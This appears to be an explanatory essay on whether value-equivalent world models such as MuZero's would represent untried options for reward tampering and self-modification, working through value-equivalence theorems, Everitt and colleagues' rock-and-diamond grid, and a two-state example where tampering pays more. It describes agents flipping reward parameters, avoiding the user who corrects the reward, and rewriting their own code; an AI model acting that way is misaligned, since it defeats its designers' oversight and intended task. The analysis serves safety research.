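# Would value-equivalent models notice opportunities for reward tampering and self-modification?

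## What value-equivalent models learn, and what tampering and self-modification are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it gradually adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Some agents also learn a model of their environment, which they use to predict an action's consequences before taking it. Most such models are trained to predict what the agent will observe next. A value-equivalent model only has to predict the rewards and the totals they add up to accurately, and may be wrong about everything else. MuZero, a game-playing system that DeepMind presented in 2019, is the best-known agent with such a model.

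A long-standing worry about agents that maximise reward is that one with enough reach could interfere with the process that produces its reward, typically a program on a nearby computer, and collect the reward without doing the task. It might also be able to rewrite parts of itself. Would a value-equivalent model, fitted to the returns of the policies its agent has followed, contain such options before the agent had tried any of them? The papers that define value equivalence do not discuss tampering, so any answer has to combine their results with separate work on how agents corrupt their rewards. Conclusions drawn from that combination are inferences, even where the results on both sides are published.

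### States, returns and the Bellman update

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, where a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. The value function v_π of a policy π gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows π.

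Nobody has to add up an endless series of rewards to find v_π. One can begin with an arbitrary guess v about how good each state is and correct it with the Bellman update:

(T_π v)(s) = expected value of [ reward + γ · v(next state) ], with the action drawn from π in state s

Suppose a robot is in a hallway and γ = 0.9. If it turns left, it earns a reward of 1 and enters a workshop with a current estimated value of 10. If it turns right, it earns no reward and enters a storeroom with an estimated value of 20. Turning left is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and turning right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the policy chooses each direction with equal probability, the hallway's updated value is 14. Repeating this update in every state makes any initial estimates converge to v_π.

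A learning agent does not know the rewards and transition probabilities that this calculation needs, so it computes its updates from a model's estimates of both.

### Two definitions of value equivalence

How good do the estimates have to be? Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, answer that a model only has to be right for the policies and functions to which the agent will apply it. Let Π be a set of policies and V a set of functions that assign a number to each state. Write T for the environment's Bellman update and T′ for the one computed from the model. The model is value equivalent to the environment with respect to Π and V if and only if

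T_π v = T′_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

Suppose the robot always turns left, which in reality always takes it to the workshop. In a false model, turning left leads half the time to the storeroom, where v is 20, and half the time to a cellar, where v is 0. The model's update is 1 + 0.9 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 0) = 10, the same as in the real hallway. The model therefore passes for this one policy and this one v, although it is wrong about where a left turn leads.

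A model trained to predict the next state or observation would never learn that cellar. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, penalises any gap between the real and modelled distributions of next states, averaged over the states and actions in the data, whether or not the gap matters for reward. The value-equivalence loss penalises only the gap between T_π v and T′_π v, summed over the chosen policies and functions. Grimm and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood model can miss value equivalence even when the agent could have represented a perfectly value-equivalent model. A maximum-likelihood model with limited capacity devotes some of it to detail that planning never uses.

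They also compared the two losses on two small domains, "four rooms" and "catch", and on balancing a pole on a cart. The agent gathered data by picking actions uniformly at random, fitted a model with one loss or the other, planned with it, and then acted in the real environment. The value-equivalent models did better, most clearly when the experimenters restricted the models' capacity. Because the data came from random actions and the set Π held one policy for each action, no action went systematically untried. This matters for tampering because the experiments didn't test how value-equivalent models perform when the data leave out some of the available actions.

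The second definition drops the set of functions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, apply the update k times instead of once and let k grow without limit. Whatever function one starts from, the result is then the policy's own value function, so only the policies remain to be chosen. A model is proper value equivalent with respect to Π if

v′_π = v_π for every π in Π,

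where v′_π is the value function that the model implies. Go back to the hallway. If 10, 20 and 0 are the true values of the three rooms for the policy that always turns left, and the model is right about the rest of the building, then the model with the false cellar is proper value equivalent for that policy. Replace v with a function that puts the cellar at 5, and the false model's update comes to 12.25 while the real one stays at 10. That breaks the match under the 2020 definition if the new function belongs to V. It does no harm under the 2021 definition, because the new function is not the value function of the policy. Proper value equivalence is therefore the weaker requirement whenever V includes the value functions of the policies in Π.

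A value-equivalent model can differ greatly from the real environment. Grimm and colleagues drew a random model of the four-rooms grid from those that give every policy its correct value. Its trajectories contained many diagonal moves that are impossible in the real grid, but the errors cancelled out when values were computed. They also prove that if some feature of the state, such as the background of an image, has no effect on the value of any policy in the set Π, a proper value-equivalent model may give that feature any behaviour. Enlarging Π leaves fewer admissible models, but even the full set of policies does not always determine the environment uniquely.

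### How MuZero works

MuZero is where these definitions meet a working system. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, reported that it matched AlphaZero, its superhuman predecessor, at Go, chess and shogi without AlphaZero's access to the rules, and that it set a new record across 57 Atari video games. Its model consists of three neural networks that share one training procedure:

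- The representation function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t). In Atari the input is the last 32 screen images together with the last 32 actions.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and a new hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f reads a hidden state and returns action probabilities and a value: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

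A hidden state only has to support predictions of reward, value and policy, so it need not match the true state of the game or hold enough information to reconstruct the screen.

To choose a move, MuZero searches a tree of hidden states. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation walks down the tree from the present state, at every node taking the action with the highest score

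Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) · c.

Q is the action's average value so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. N(s, a) is the number of visits to the action, and N(s) is the total for all actions at the node. P is the policy prior, the probability that f assigns to the action, and c stays close to 1.25 at these search sizes. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, it calls g and f once each to add a node, then uses the predicted rewards and the new node's value to update Q along the path. After the last simulation, the visit counts at the root become the search policy, from which MuZero draws its real action. The search also estimates the value of the present state.

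The prior strongly influences which actions the search tries. After 49 visits to a node, an unvisited action with a prior of 0.001 has a bonus of about 0.001 × 7 × 1.25, which is less than 0.01. If another action has an average value of 0.5, a search of 50 simulations will probably never try the unvisited one. Schrittwieser and colleagues rely on this effect to handle illegal moves. MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the root, where it can consult the environment, and doesn't do so deeper in the tree because the network "rapidly learns not to predict actions that never occur" in its training trajectories. The prior would probably also shrink for legal actions the agent has never tried, because the training data don't distinguish them from illegal ones.

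Training works on recorded play. A buffer holds recent experience: a million games in the board-game runs, 125,000 sequences of 200 moves in Atari. The training procedure picks a position from the buffer, applies h, and then runs g forward for five steps, feeding in *the actions that the agent really took*. At each step it compares the three predictions with three targets:

| Prediction | Target | Where the target comes from |
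|---|---|---|
| Reward | The reward the environment gave at that step | Executed behaviour only |
| Value | The next n real rewards, discounted, plus the discounted search value of the state n steps on | Executed behaviour, then the model's own estimate |
| Policy | The search policy at that step | Search inside the model |

The loss adds up the three errors over the steps, along with a small penalty on large parameters. In symbols, with u for real rewards and ν for the search value, the value target is

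z(t) = u(t+1) + γ·u(t+2) + … + γⁿ⁻¹·u(t+n) + γⁿ·ν(t+n).

In Atari, n is 10. Board games have no intermediate rewards, so there is no reward loss, and the value target is the final result of the game.

A variant called MuZero Reanalyze makes more use of old data by returning to recorded positions and running the search again with the latest parameters. The new search policy is the policy target in 80% of updates. A recent copy of the network also recomputes the estimate at the tail of the value target, and n falls to 5. With 200 million frames per game, this version reached a median score of 731% of human level, against 431% for the best earlier method that Schrittwieser and colleagues list at that amount of data. The rewards in the recorded sequences stay the same. Reanalysis can change MuZero's estimate of what it should have done at an old position, but it adds no data on what would have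 happened if MuZero had done it.

### Executed and imagined policies

People sometimes describe a value-equivalent model as accurate for "the policies the agent has considered". For MuZero, this phrase has two possible meanings, which lead to different conclusions about tampering.

An executed policy is one that the agent has followed in the environment, so real rewards can correct the model's predictions for it. An imagined policy, or an imagined sequence of actions, exists only inside the search. For each move in Go, MuZero runs 800 simulations through its model and then plays one stone, so it gets feedback from the environment on only one of the many continuations it considered.

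Imagined sequences affect training by shaping the search policy, which is the target for the prior, and the search value at the end of the value target. So MuZero does not fit its model only to real returns. But the contribution from imagined sequences comes from the model itself. If the model underrates an action that the agent has never taken, the search will rarely visit it, the prior for it will fall, and no observed reward will correct the estimate. If the model instead overrates the action, the search will favor it, the agent will take it, and the real reward will enter the buffer.

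Grimm and colleagues (2021) show that, for a single policy, the behaviour policy that generates the data, the squared proper value-equivalence error is at most a constant times MuZero's expected loss. Driving the loss down therefore drives this error down. The derivation, which they acknowledge abstracts away many details, replaces MuZero's actual loss with a squared error, treats the search value as equal to the network's own value, and assumes that the value errors are not concentrated in rarely visited states. The bound also weights each state by how often the behaviour policy visits it, so a state that the agent never enters has no weight.

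Earlier policies can also shape what the model learns, because a replay buffer contains play from past versions of the agent. Grimm and colleagues also stored the past policies themselves, with their value functions, and added a loss term for each, which improved the median Atari score in runs of 500 million frames. The agent had still followed all of these extra policies. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, makes the corresponding point about economic models of agents that learn with a mistaken theory of the world. Such an agent sees data only along the paths its behaviour visits, so it can settle on a wrong model that its own data never contradict. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that MuZero's models are poor at evaluating policies that differ greatly from the one that collected the data.

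From here on, "untried option" means an action or sequence of actions that no executed policy has taken in the relevant state, even if the search has considered it many times.

### Reward tampering and self-modification

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives, from the intended reward, which is the number it would receive if the reward process tracked the task its designers had in mind. The standard framework treats the two as one. An agent tampers when it raises its observed reward by interfering with the process that produces it, instead of doing the task. The agent may interfere with the reward function itself, including any human feedback that trains it, or with the information about the world that the function takes as input. Everitt and colleagues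 set aside the related problem of gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly chosen reward without interfering with the reward process.

Their running example is a small grid. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them, and the designers want diamonds, and no rocks, in a goal area. At each time step the observed reward is

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

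The two parameters sit on tiles of the grid, and each flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its tile. Another tile represents the user. Visiting it sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The parameters start at the wrong values, so the agent is rewarded for rocks instead of diamonds. The designers are counting on the agent to visit the user and stay off the parameter tiles.

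Everitt and colleagues work out that an agent maximising observed reward does best by setting both parameters to +1 and then gathering both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, the agent observes a reward of 2 at every time step, while the intended reward is 1 − 1 = 0. Avoiding the user also counts as tampering, because it keeps a faulty reward function from being corrected. An agent can therefore tamper by taking a detour, which makes the option harder to spot than if tampering always meant hacking the reward program.

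Self-modification is an action in the environment that changes the agent's own parameters, policy or learning process. Everitt and colleagues discuss a design that predates MuZero, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, which can change any part of their own source code, including their reward function. Self-modification can also be reward tampering, as when such an agent rewrites its reward function, but it need not be. An agent that froze its own weights or made itself explore less would modify itself without changing the reward process. Ordinary training also changes the agent's parameters, but it is not self-modification in this sense because the agent does not choose it as an action.

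The environments in which Schrittwieser and colleagues ran MuZero offer no obvious way to tamper with rewards or self-modify. A Go program places stones, and an Atari agent has 18 joystick actions. But ordinary moves can sometimes reach the machinery behind a game. Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. The bug is real, but their example of a learning agent that finds it and sets its own score is so far hypothetical. It still illustrates an untried option well, because the sequence combines familiar button presses in a new way.

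### What it would mean to register an option

Whether a model would notice tampering depends on what "notice" means. The word can mean three things, and a model may do one without the others.

A model may *distinguish* an option, meaning that its predictions or hidden states differ when the agent takes it. In the grid, for example, standing on the rock parameter's tile leads to a different hidden state from standing on an empty tile next to it. A model may also *predict* the option's return correctly, which requires accounting for the fact that rocks in the goal area add to the reward instead of subtracting from it after the agent flips the parameter. Finally, a model may *identify* the option as tampering or as a change to the agent itself.

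A model can treat two tiles differently and still be wrong about both. It can also predict returns correctly without distinguishing the routes that lead to them. If an honest route and a tampering route lead to the same return, a model may merge them and still be value-equivalent. It can't do this if the tampering route leads to a higher return, provided that some policy in Π takes that route.

Identifying tampering requires information that MuZero's training does not supply. Its model outputs a reward, a value and a set of action probabilities, and none of its training targets indicates that an action was illegitimate. A better-trained model of the same type would lack this information too. Everitt and colleagues point out that tampering cannot be determined from a standard Markov decision process alone, because one also has to know which part of the environment is supposed to be the reward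 function and what the designers were assuming about the agent's behaviour. Without that knowledge, the parameter tiles are just tiles that are rewarding to stand on. A hidden state might still happen to encode something that a researcher could read as "this changes my reward function", but value equivalence does not require it. The remaining dispute is therefore about distinguishing and predicting.

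Registering an option in any of these senses is also different from choosing it. An agent can step on a parameter tile by accident, even if its model doesn't distinguish the tile from the floor. Everitt and colleagues describe designs in which the agent scores every imagined future with its present reward function. Such an agent could foresee exactly what the tile does and, under suitable assumptions, have no reason to step on it. MuZero lacks this safeguard because its search maximises predicted observed reward. If its model correctly predicted that flipping the parameter would yield more reward, its search would favour stepping on the tile.

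## The case that untried options stay unrepresented

A planner that maximises predicted reward will tamper only if its model predicts that tampering yields more reward. A value-equivalent model arguably won't predict this until the agent has tried tampering. Such a model only has to be right about a chosen set of policies. If none of those policies tampers, the model can be badly wrong about tampering and still be value-equivalent. Grimm and colleagues proved the theorems behind this argument, but applying them to tampering is an inference.

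### A model that fits and still misses tampering

Take an environment with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9:

| State | Work | Tamper |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Pays 1, stays in S0 | Pays 0, leads to S1 |
| S1 | Pays 10, stays in S1 | Pays 0, stays in S1 |

One can read S0 and S1 as the same room with different reward settings, much like the reward parameters in Everitt and colleagues' grid. The setting in S0 is the one the designers chose, but in S1 the agent has changed it, and the same work earns ten times as much reward.

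Always working is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from S0 and 100 from S1. Tampering once and then working is worth 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90 from S0, so an agent with a perfect model would tamper immediately.

Suppose the agent has only ever worked, and Π, the set of policies for which the model has to be right, contains only "always Work". Suppose also that the model matches the environment except that, in S0, it falsely predicts that Tamper gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent in S0. This model gives "always Work" its true value in both states. It also gives the right one-step update for that policy from any starting function, because the policy never selects Tamper. The model is therefore value equivalent under both the 2020 and the 2021 definitions.

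In the false model, tampering once and then going back to work is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Continuing to work is worth 10, so the planner keeps working. Its predictions about working stay correct, so more experience of working will never expose the mistake.

The false model distinguishes Tamper from Work, since it predicts a reward of 0 for one and 1 for the other. But it gets the return wrong by 81.

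### How much the policy set pins down

The number of such false models depends on the size of Π and V. Enlarging Π leaves fewer admissible models, and Grimm and colleagues (2020) show that enlarging V does too, since a model that matches the environment for every member of a set also matches it for every member of any subset. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) notes that the space of exactly value-equivalent models grows as the two sets shrink. If Π and V contain every policy and every function, the only model that can remain is the environment itself, and none remains if the agent's model class excludes it. If the class includes the environment, that model is admissible for every choice of Π and V, however narrow.

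An agent with a narrow history therefore has many admissible models, and the true one is among them.

Adding a policy to Π doesn't always rule out more models. Grimm and colleagues identify which policies do, using a construction they call the pointwise span. A policy is in the pointwise span of Π if, in every state, its action probabilities are a weighted sum of those assigned by the policies in Π. The weights can be negative and can differ between states, as long as the results are valid probabilities. A model that is value equivalent for Π is also value equivalent for every policy in the span, because the Bellman update is linear in the action probabilities and a weighted sum of policies therefore produces the same weighted sum of updates.

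In the two-state environment, this has a striking consequence. Add to Π a second policy that tampers in S0 with probability 0.1 and otherwise works, and let V contain the values of "always Work", which are 10 and 100. Applied to these values, the true one-step update for the new policy in S0 is

0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 10) + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 100) = 9 + 9 = 18.

The false model gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9, so it is no longer admissible. Any model that remains must give 18 for the mixed policy and 10 for "always Work", and only one value for Tamper is compatible with both:

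10 × 18 − 9 × 10 = 90.

Weighting the two policies by 10 and −9 gives Tamper a probability of 1 in S0. This puts the policy "tamper in S0, then work" in the pointwise span, although the agent has never followed it. The same method would work if the agent tampered one time in a million, because the definition requires exact equality.

But if every policy in Π gives Tamper a probability of 0 in S0, every weighted sum gives it 0 too. An agent could follow thousands of such policies and still learn nothing about Tamper in S0. Taking Tamper in another state doesn't help, because the pointwise span treats each state separately. This is the strongest support the theorems offer for the view that untried options stay unrepresented.

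#### Counting what remains free

Grimm and colleagues also put a number on the freedom that remains. Suppose that the agent already knows the rewards, so that only the transition probabilities are open. With |S| states and |A| actions, a model then has (|S| − 1) × |S| × |A| numbers to fill in. If Π contains m independent policies and V contains k independent functions, the remaining freedom is at most

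|S| × (|S||A| − mk).

The four-rooms grid in Grimm and colleagues (2021) has 104 states and four actions, which makes 42,848 free numbers. Four policies that each always take a different action, together with 104 independent functions, reduce the bound to 0, leaving only the true model. Without one of those policies, the bound is 104 × (416 − 312) = 10,816. Adding functions can't lower it, because a grid of 104 states has only 104 independent functions. Nearly all of the remaining freedom concerns the action that the missing policy would have taken. Grimm and colleagues conclude more generally that with fewer independent policies than actions, the model's effects can't be fully determined for every action, however large V is.

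The bound can be loose. For the two-state environment with one policy and one function, it is 6, which is more than the model's 4 free numbers. The proof also treats policies as independent in every state, whereas a policy that tampers may differ from the others in just one state. Such a policy adds one equation per function, and that equation applies only to the state where the policy differs.

#### Trying an action may not be enough

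Trying an option once need not force the model to value it correctly, because the definition uses averages over a policy's actions. Suppose Π contained the mixed policy but not "always Work". A model that valued Work at 20 and Tamper at 0 would also satisfy the definition, since 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18.

MuZero largely avoids this problem because it trains its dynamics function on the actions that the agent took, one at a time. Grimm and colleagues (2020) describe MuZero's Π as the action sequences that its current policy generates. They conjecture that MuZero performs well because this variety of policies, along with the many functions it predicts, may be enough to approximately span what planning requires in complex environments. Even if they are right, Π still leaves out any sequence that the policy never generates.

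The choice of functions in V also matters. If every function in V gives S0 and S1 the same value, the one-step update for Tamper is the same whether Tamper leads to S1 or changes nothing. The false model then passes the value-equivalence test even if the agent has tampered many times. This could happen to an agent that approximates its value function by grouping states into clusters. Grimm and colleagues point out that such an agent can't distinguish two models that agree on the transitions between clusters. If the clusters ignore the reward setting, the agent can't detect a change in it.

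Designers have a reason to keep V small when a model's capacity is limited. In *Approximate Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and Singh (2022) trained models of the four-rooms grid while restricting the rank of their transition matrices, which limits how much detail a model can hold. Some of the most restricted models led to better plans when they had to match fewer functions. The experiment varied the functions but not the policies, so it isn't direct evidence about untried actions. It does suggest that a model can perform well and yet may be imprecise even about consequences its agent has experienced.

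The same paper replaces exact equality with a tolerance for error, which considerably weakens the one-in-a-million claim. For functions, Grimm, Barreto and Singh show that if the sizes of the weights in a weighted sum add up to c, the error can grow by a factor of c. In the corresponding calculation for policies, the example's weights of 10 and −9 can magnify an error 19 times. If the agent tampered with probability 0.001, the weights would be 1,000 and −999, and an error of only 0.05 in each update could shift the inferred value of Tamper by about 100, enough to hide the entire advantage of tampering. So when the fit is only approximate, a policy that almost never tampers constrains the model hardly more than a policy that never tampers.

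### Removing one policy from the set

Proper value equivalence is the weaker of the two definitions and, as Rawat notes, matches MuZero's training objective most directly. A model can also more easily satisfy it while missing tampering.

Grimm and colleagues (2021) prove that a model is proper value equivalent for Π exactly when, for each policy in Π, the model's Bellman update leaves that policy's true value function unchanged. This condition tests each policy only on its own values. The subtraction that gave 90 can no longer be used, because it relied on testing the mixed policy on the values of "always Work".

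The true value of the mixed policy from S0 is about 52.1, which solves v = 0.9 × (1 + 0.9v) + 0.1 × 90. A model in which Tamper gives a reward of 43.1 and the agent stays in S0 assigns the mixed policy the same value. It also leaves "always Work" at 10, so it is proper value equivalent for both policies. In this model, tampering once and then working has a value of 52.1 instead of 90. A planner that used the model would tamper, but it would predict a reward of 43.1 each time it repeated the action, when the actual reward is 0. MuZero's separate reward loss would penalise this error, because the recorded reward for Tamper is 0. With that reward fixed, a model can match the values of both policies only if Tamper leads to S1.

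#### When planning comes out right

Proper value equivalence can still be enough for perfect planning. Grimm and colleagues prove that if Π contains every policy, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. It is enough for Π to contain every deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in a given state. This is because the best deterministic policy in the environment and the best one in the model both belong to Π, so the model gives each its true value. If the environment's best policy were better, the model would rank it higher too.

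"Optimal" here means optimal for observed reward. In the two-state environment, the optimal policy tampers, so every model that satisfies the theorem's condition leads the planner to tamper. The guarantee that makes these models attractive for planning also means that the planner will find tampering wherever it is the best way to collect that reward.

An agent is unlikely to meet the condition by acting. An environment with 104 states and four actions has 4¹⁰⁴ deterministic policies, or about 4 × 10⁶². Grimm and colleagues say it is not feasible to enforce equivalence for all of them.

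#### What one missing policy can hide

Grimm and colleagues also consider what happens when a single deterministic policy is missing. Equivalence for the other policies doesn't determine the value that the model gives the missing one. If the missing policy is the only optimal one and the model undervalues it, the planner will choose a worse policy. They use this argument to show that their guarantee can't extend to a larger class of models without further information about the environment or the agent.

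The two-state environment has four deterministic policies, and the false model from earlier, where Tamper does nothing in S0, is right about three of them:

| Action in S0 | Action in S1 | True value from S0 | Value in the false model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 10 | 10 |
| Work | Tamper | 10 | 10 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 90 | 0 |

From S1, all four policies have the same values in the model as in the environment. The model gets only the best policy wrong. That policy's value in the false model is 0 rather than 9 because it tampers whenever it is in S0, and so never leaves S0 in that model. If Π contains only the first three policies, the false model is proper value equivalent, and its planner chooses a policy worth 10 when the best policy is worth 90.

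The third policy also takes Tamper in S0. An agent following it would have changed the reward setting but then kept tampering instead of working, so it would never have found out what the change was worth. The untried option is the sequence Tamper then Work, although the agent has tried each action separately. The model would fail the 2020 definition if V contained the values of "always Work", because the update for Tamper would then be 90 in the environment and 9 in the model.

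Results for approximate models don't weaken this conclusion. Grimm and colleagues (2022) extend the guarantees to models that only roughly satisfy the definition, and show that the value lost by planning with such a model is at most twice its largest error over all policies. For the false model, the largest error is 90, so the bound allows a loss of up to 180. The actual loss is 80, so the bound holds, but it is useless here because no policy in this environment is worth more than 100. Their sharper results vary the functions and the number of Bellman updates but keep the same policies, so they can't make up for a missing policy.

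### Is the reward setting a superfluous feature?

The result on irrelevant features seems at first to be enough alone to make the case that tampering stays unrepresented. In their proof, Grimm and colleagues (2021) let y be the irrelevant feature and x the rest of the state. For any value y₀, they construct a model in which the rewards and the behaviour of x match the environment, but y always moves to y₀ and stays there. The policies keep their correct values because those values don't depend on y.

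Now let y be the reward setting, and let y₀ be the position the designers left it in. The construction then gives a model in which no action by the agent can change the setting, just as Tamper cannot change it in S0 in the false model. If the theorem applied, such a model would be admissible for any agent that had never tampered.

But the theorem doesn't apply as it stands, because its condition covers all states, including those the agent has never reached. "Always Work" is worth 10 in S0 and 100 in S1, which differ only in the reward setting, so the setting affects the value of a policy that never changes it. Even if Π contains only "always Work", a proper value-equivalent model has to give S1 a value of 100.

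The false model meets this requirement. It values S1 correctly and is wrong only about how to get there. This is a much smaller error than leaving tampering out of the model entirely. If something else led such a model to predict that Tamper reaches S1, its planner would already have the right value for S1.

#### States that the agent has visited

Training on real experience drops the requirement on S1 if the agent never visits it. The loss that Grimm and colleagues (2020) minimise in practice sums errors only over states from which the agent has sampled a transition, and the bound that connects MuZero's loss to proper value equivalence weights states by how often the agent visits them. An agent that has always worked, starting from S0, has no data from S1, so its training loss would be the same whether its model valued S1 at 100, 10 or nothing.

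The reward setting has never varied in the states this agent has visited, so no prediction in the training data depends on it. Only under this condition is the setting a superfluous feature in the sense that matters for tampering. This conclusion follows from the lack of data in which the setting varies, and the theorem is an analogy.

*Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) analyses a related loss. For each state and action, the loss takes the squared difference between the expected value of the next state under the model and in the environment, then multiplies it by μ(s, a), the weight of that state and action in the data. An untried action has a μ of 0, so the model can predict anything for it without increasing the loss. The same is true of maximum likelihood, so this part of the argument is not specific to value equivalence.

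Voelcker and colleagues also identify a problem that does come from training on values. A value function has no meaningful output for states far from its training data, but a model can still reach a low loss by predicting one of these states if the value function happens to assign it the right value. In the two-state environment, suppose an untrained value function gives S1 a value of 10. A model could then predict that *Work* leads from S0 to S1, and the value loss would not penalize this error, because S0 is also worth 10. The model would then include a route to the tampered state, but under the wrong action.

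Such errors can persist after the value function improves. Voelcker and colleagues tested how well models kept up with a changing value function on the task of swinging a pendulum upright. With linear models, the value-based loss gave the lowest error of the three losses compared. With neural networks, it quickly diverged, while the standard squared error on next states did not. Their models predict the next state directly, which MuZero's model does not do, so the result may not carry over. But MuZero's transitions are also underconstrained, since, as Rawat points out, they have no training target of their own.

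### Unconstrained does not mean absent

Everything up to this point shows that a value-equivalent model *may* be wrong about an untried option. It doesn't follow that the model *will* be wrong, or that it will be wrong in the direction that keeps the agent from tampering. The true model remains admissible for any Π and V, provided that the agent is able to represent it. Here are four models that an agent with no experience except working in S0 could end up with:

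| Tamper in S0, according to the model | Value of S1 in the model | Value of tampering once, then working | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 0, stays in S0 | 100 | 9 | Works |
| Pays 0, leads to S1 (the truth) | 100 | 90 | Tampers |
| Pays 20, leads to S1 | 100 | 110 | Tampers |
| Pays 0, leads to S1 | 10 | 9 | Works |

The first three models are admissible under the full definition. The fourth becomes possible when training ignores unvisited states. It distinguishes the outcome of Tamper by correctly predicting where it leads, but gets the return wrong because it doesn't predict the higher reward for working there.

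A model can lead an agent to tamper without representing anything about the reward setting. If it predicts that Tamper gives a reward of 5 and leaves the agent in S0, then the predicted return from tampering once and then working is 5 + 9 = 14, which is more than 10. The agent tampers because of an error that has nothing to do with the setting, and ends up in S1. A planner that always takes the action with the highest predicted return will leave tampering untried only if the model keeps undervaluing it.

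How much it has to undervalue it depends on the stakes. Suppose that the model correctly gives S1 a value of 100, and predicts that Tamper pays 0 and reaches S1 with probability p, staying in S0 otherwise. Tampering once and then working is then worth

0.9 × (100p + 10 × (1 − p)) = 9 + 81p,

which exceeds 10 as soon as p is greater than 1/81, or about 1.2%. A model that is wrong about Tamper by a wide margin, giving it a 5% chance of working instead of a certainty, would still send the planner after it. The larger the reward from tampering, the smaller the probability that is enough. The fact that undervaluing requires p to be below 1.2% doesn't mean that it is unlikely, however. A trained model doesn't pick p at random from between 0 and 1, and the theorems describe which models are admissible without saying how probable each of them is.

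The table also assumes a planner that evaluates every action. If MuZero's policy prior for Tamper is tiny, its search may never evaluate that action, and then even a correct prediction would not affect behaviour.

Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can do so and the event would increase its observed reward. This depends on the environment, so changing the setting is an instrumental goal in S0 whichever of the four models the agent has. They add that such goals will mainly matter for systems capable enough to make use of them, and they see no reason in principle why an advanced learning system couldn't discover the kinds of exploit that people can already see. A false model doesn't remove the incentive, but only keeps the planner from acting on it while the model stays wrong.

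Grimm and colleagues (2020) observe that all admissible models are equally good for planning with the chosen policies and functions, so one can choose among them on other grounds, such as how simple they are to represent or learn. A preference for simplicity might well favour a model in which the unused action does nothing. But nobody makes that choice explicitly when training a neural network, whose predictions for untried actions depend on how it generalises from the actions in its training data. The claim that tampering stays unrepresented until the agent tries it therefore doesn't follow from the theorems alone. It also assumes that this generalisation leaves the untried option looking no better than work.

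## The case that generalisation would reveal them before they are tried

A trained network can evaluate a chess position that was not in its training data, because the position shares features with others that were. Several writers expect a good enough reward predictor to generalise to tampering in the same way, predicting a high reward for an act the agent has never performed because what it learned from other acts implies one. They have argued this mostly in online discussions, and about agents far more capable than MuZero.

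### A reward predictor that works it out

One such discussion concerned EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns from much less data. Ye, Liu and colleagues reported in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that it achieved a median score of 116% of human performance on a benchmark that allows about two hours of play per game. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked what would happen if someone scaled the design up to superhuman general intelligence, and whether it would eventually hack its reward.

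He posted his own guess, warning that it was probably wrong. He wrote that if the part that predicts reward became good at generalising, it could predict that hacking the reward function "would yield tons of reward", and the agent would then do it. He also thought the predictor might instead have learned to predict things that merely accompanied reward in training, and might keep giving hacking a low score however much the agent learned. He asked why further training would not correct this. For an untried option, a fairly simple reason is that the low prediction keeps the agent from trying it, so the agent doesn't receive the reward that would correct the prediction.

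Kokotajlo asks about an agent that he stipulates is "sufficiently knowledgeable and capable". He considered whether such an agent might have a standing aversion to some type of action, such as lying, because its predictor always expected bad results from it, and answered that this would contradict the stipulation. The same reply works for tampering, but it makes the claim close to true by definition, because an agent that knows tampering would increase its reward will predict that it would. It still has to be shown that training on rewards and returns would produce that knowledge.

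Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI, replied that the answer depends on what "hacking" means. If an action in the environment triggers the true reward signal, EfficientZero would consider plans that include it, as far ahead as its limited search allows, and carry out whichever plan scored best. If the action instead interferes with the agent's own machinery so that its value predictions are too high, Cannell expected the agent to treat it more as people treat drugs. The agent would avoid the action to the extent that its model predicted no real reward, and otherwise might take it.

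In Everitt and colleagues' grid, the agent actually receives more reward after flipping the rock parameter, so better generalisation makes that kind of tampering more likely. It makes the drug-like kind less likely, because an accurate prediction of future reward would not favour it.

None of this describes EfficientZero as it exists. Cannell called its network just big enough to learn one Atari game, and guessed that a good approximate model of the real world would need to be about 10⁸ times larger.

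### Planning over outcomes the agent has never experienced

The pseudonymous essayist gwern gave a more general reason to expect foresight while discussing a thought experiment in which training repeatedly replaces the worst of a hundred stamp-collecting agents with copies of the best. Another commenter expected this to produce agents that repeat whatever brought in stamps before. Gwern answered that agents that plan would outcompete them, because a learned model lets an agent "plan and predict things before they have happened".

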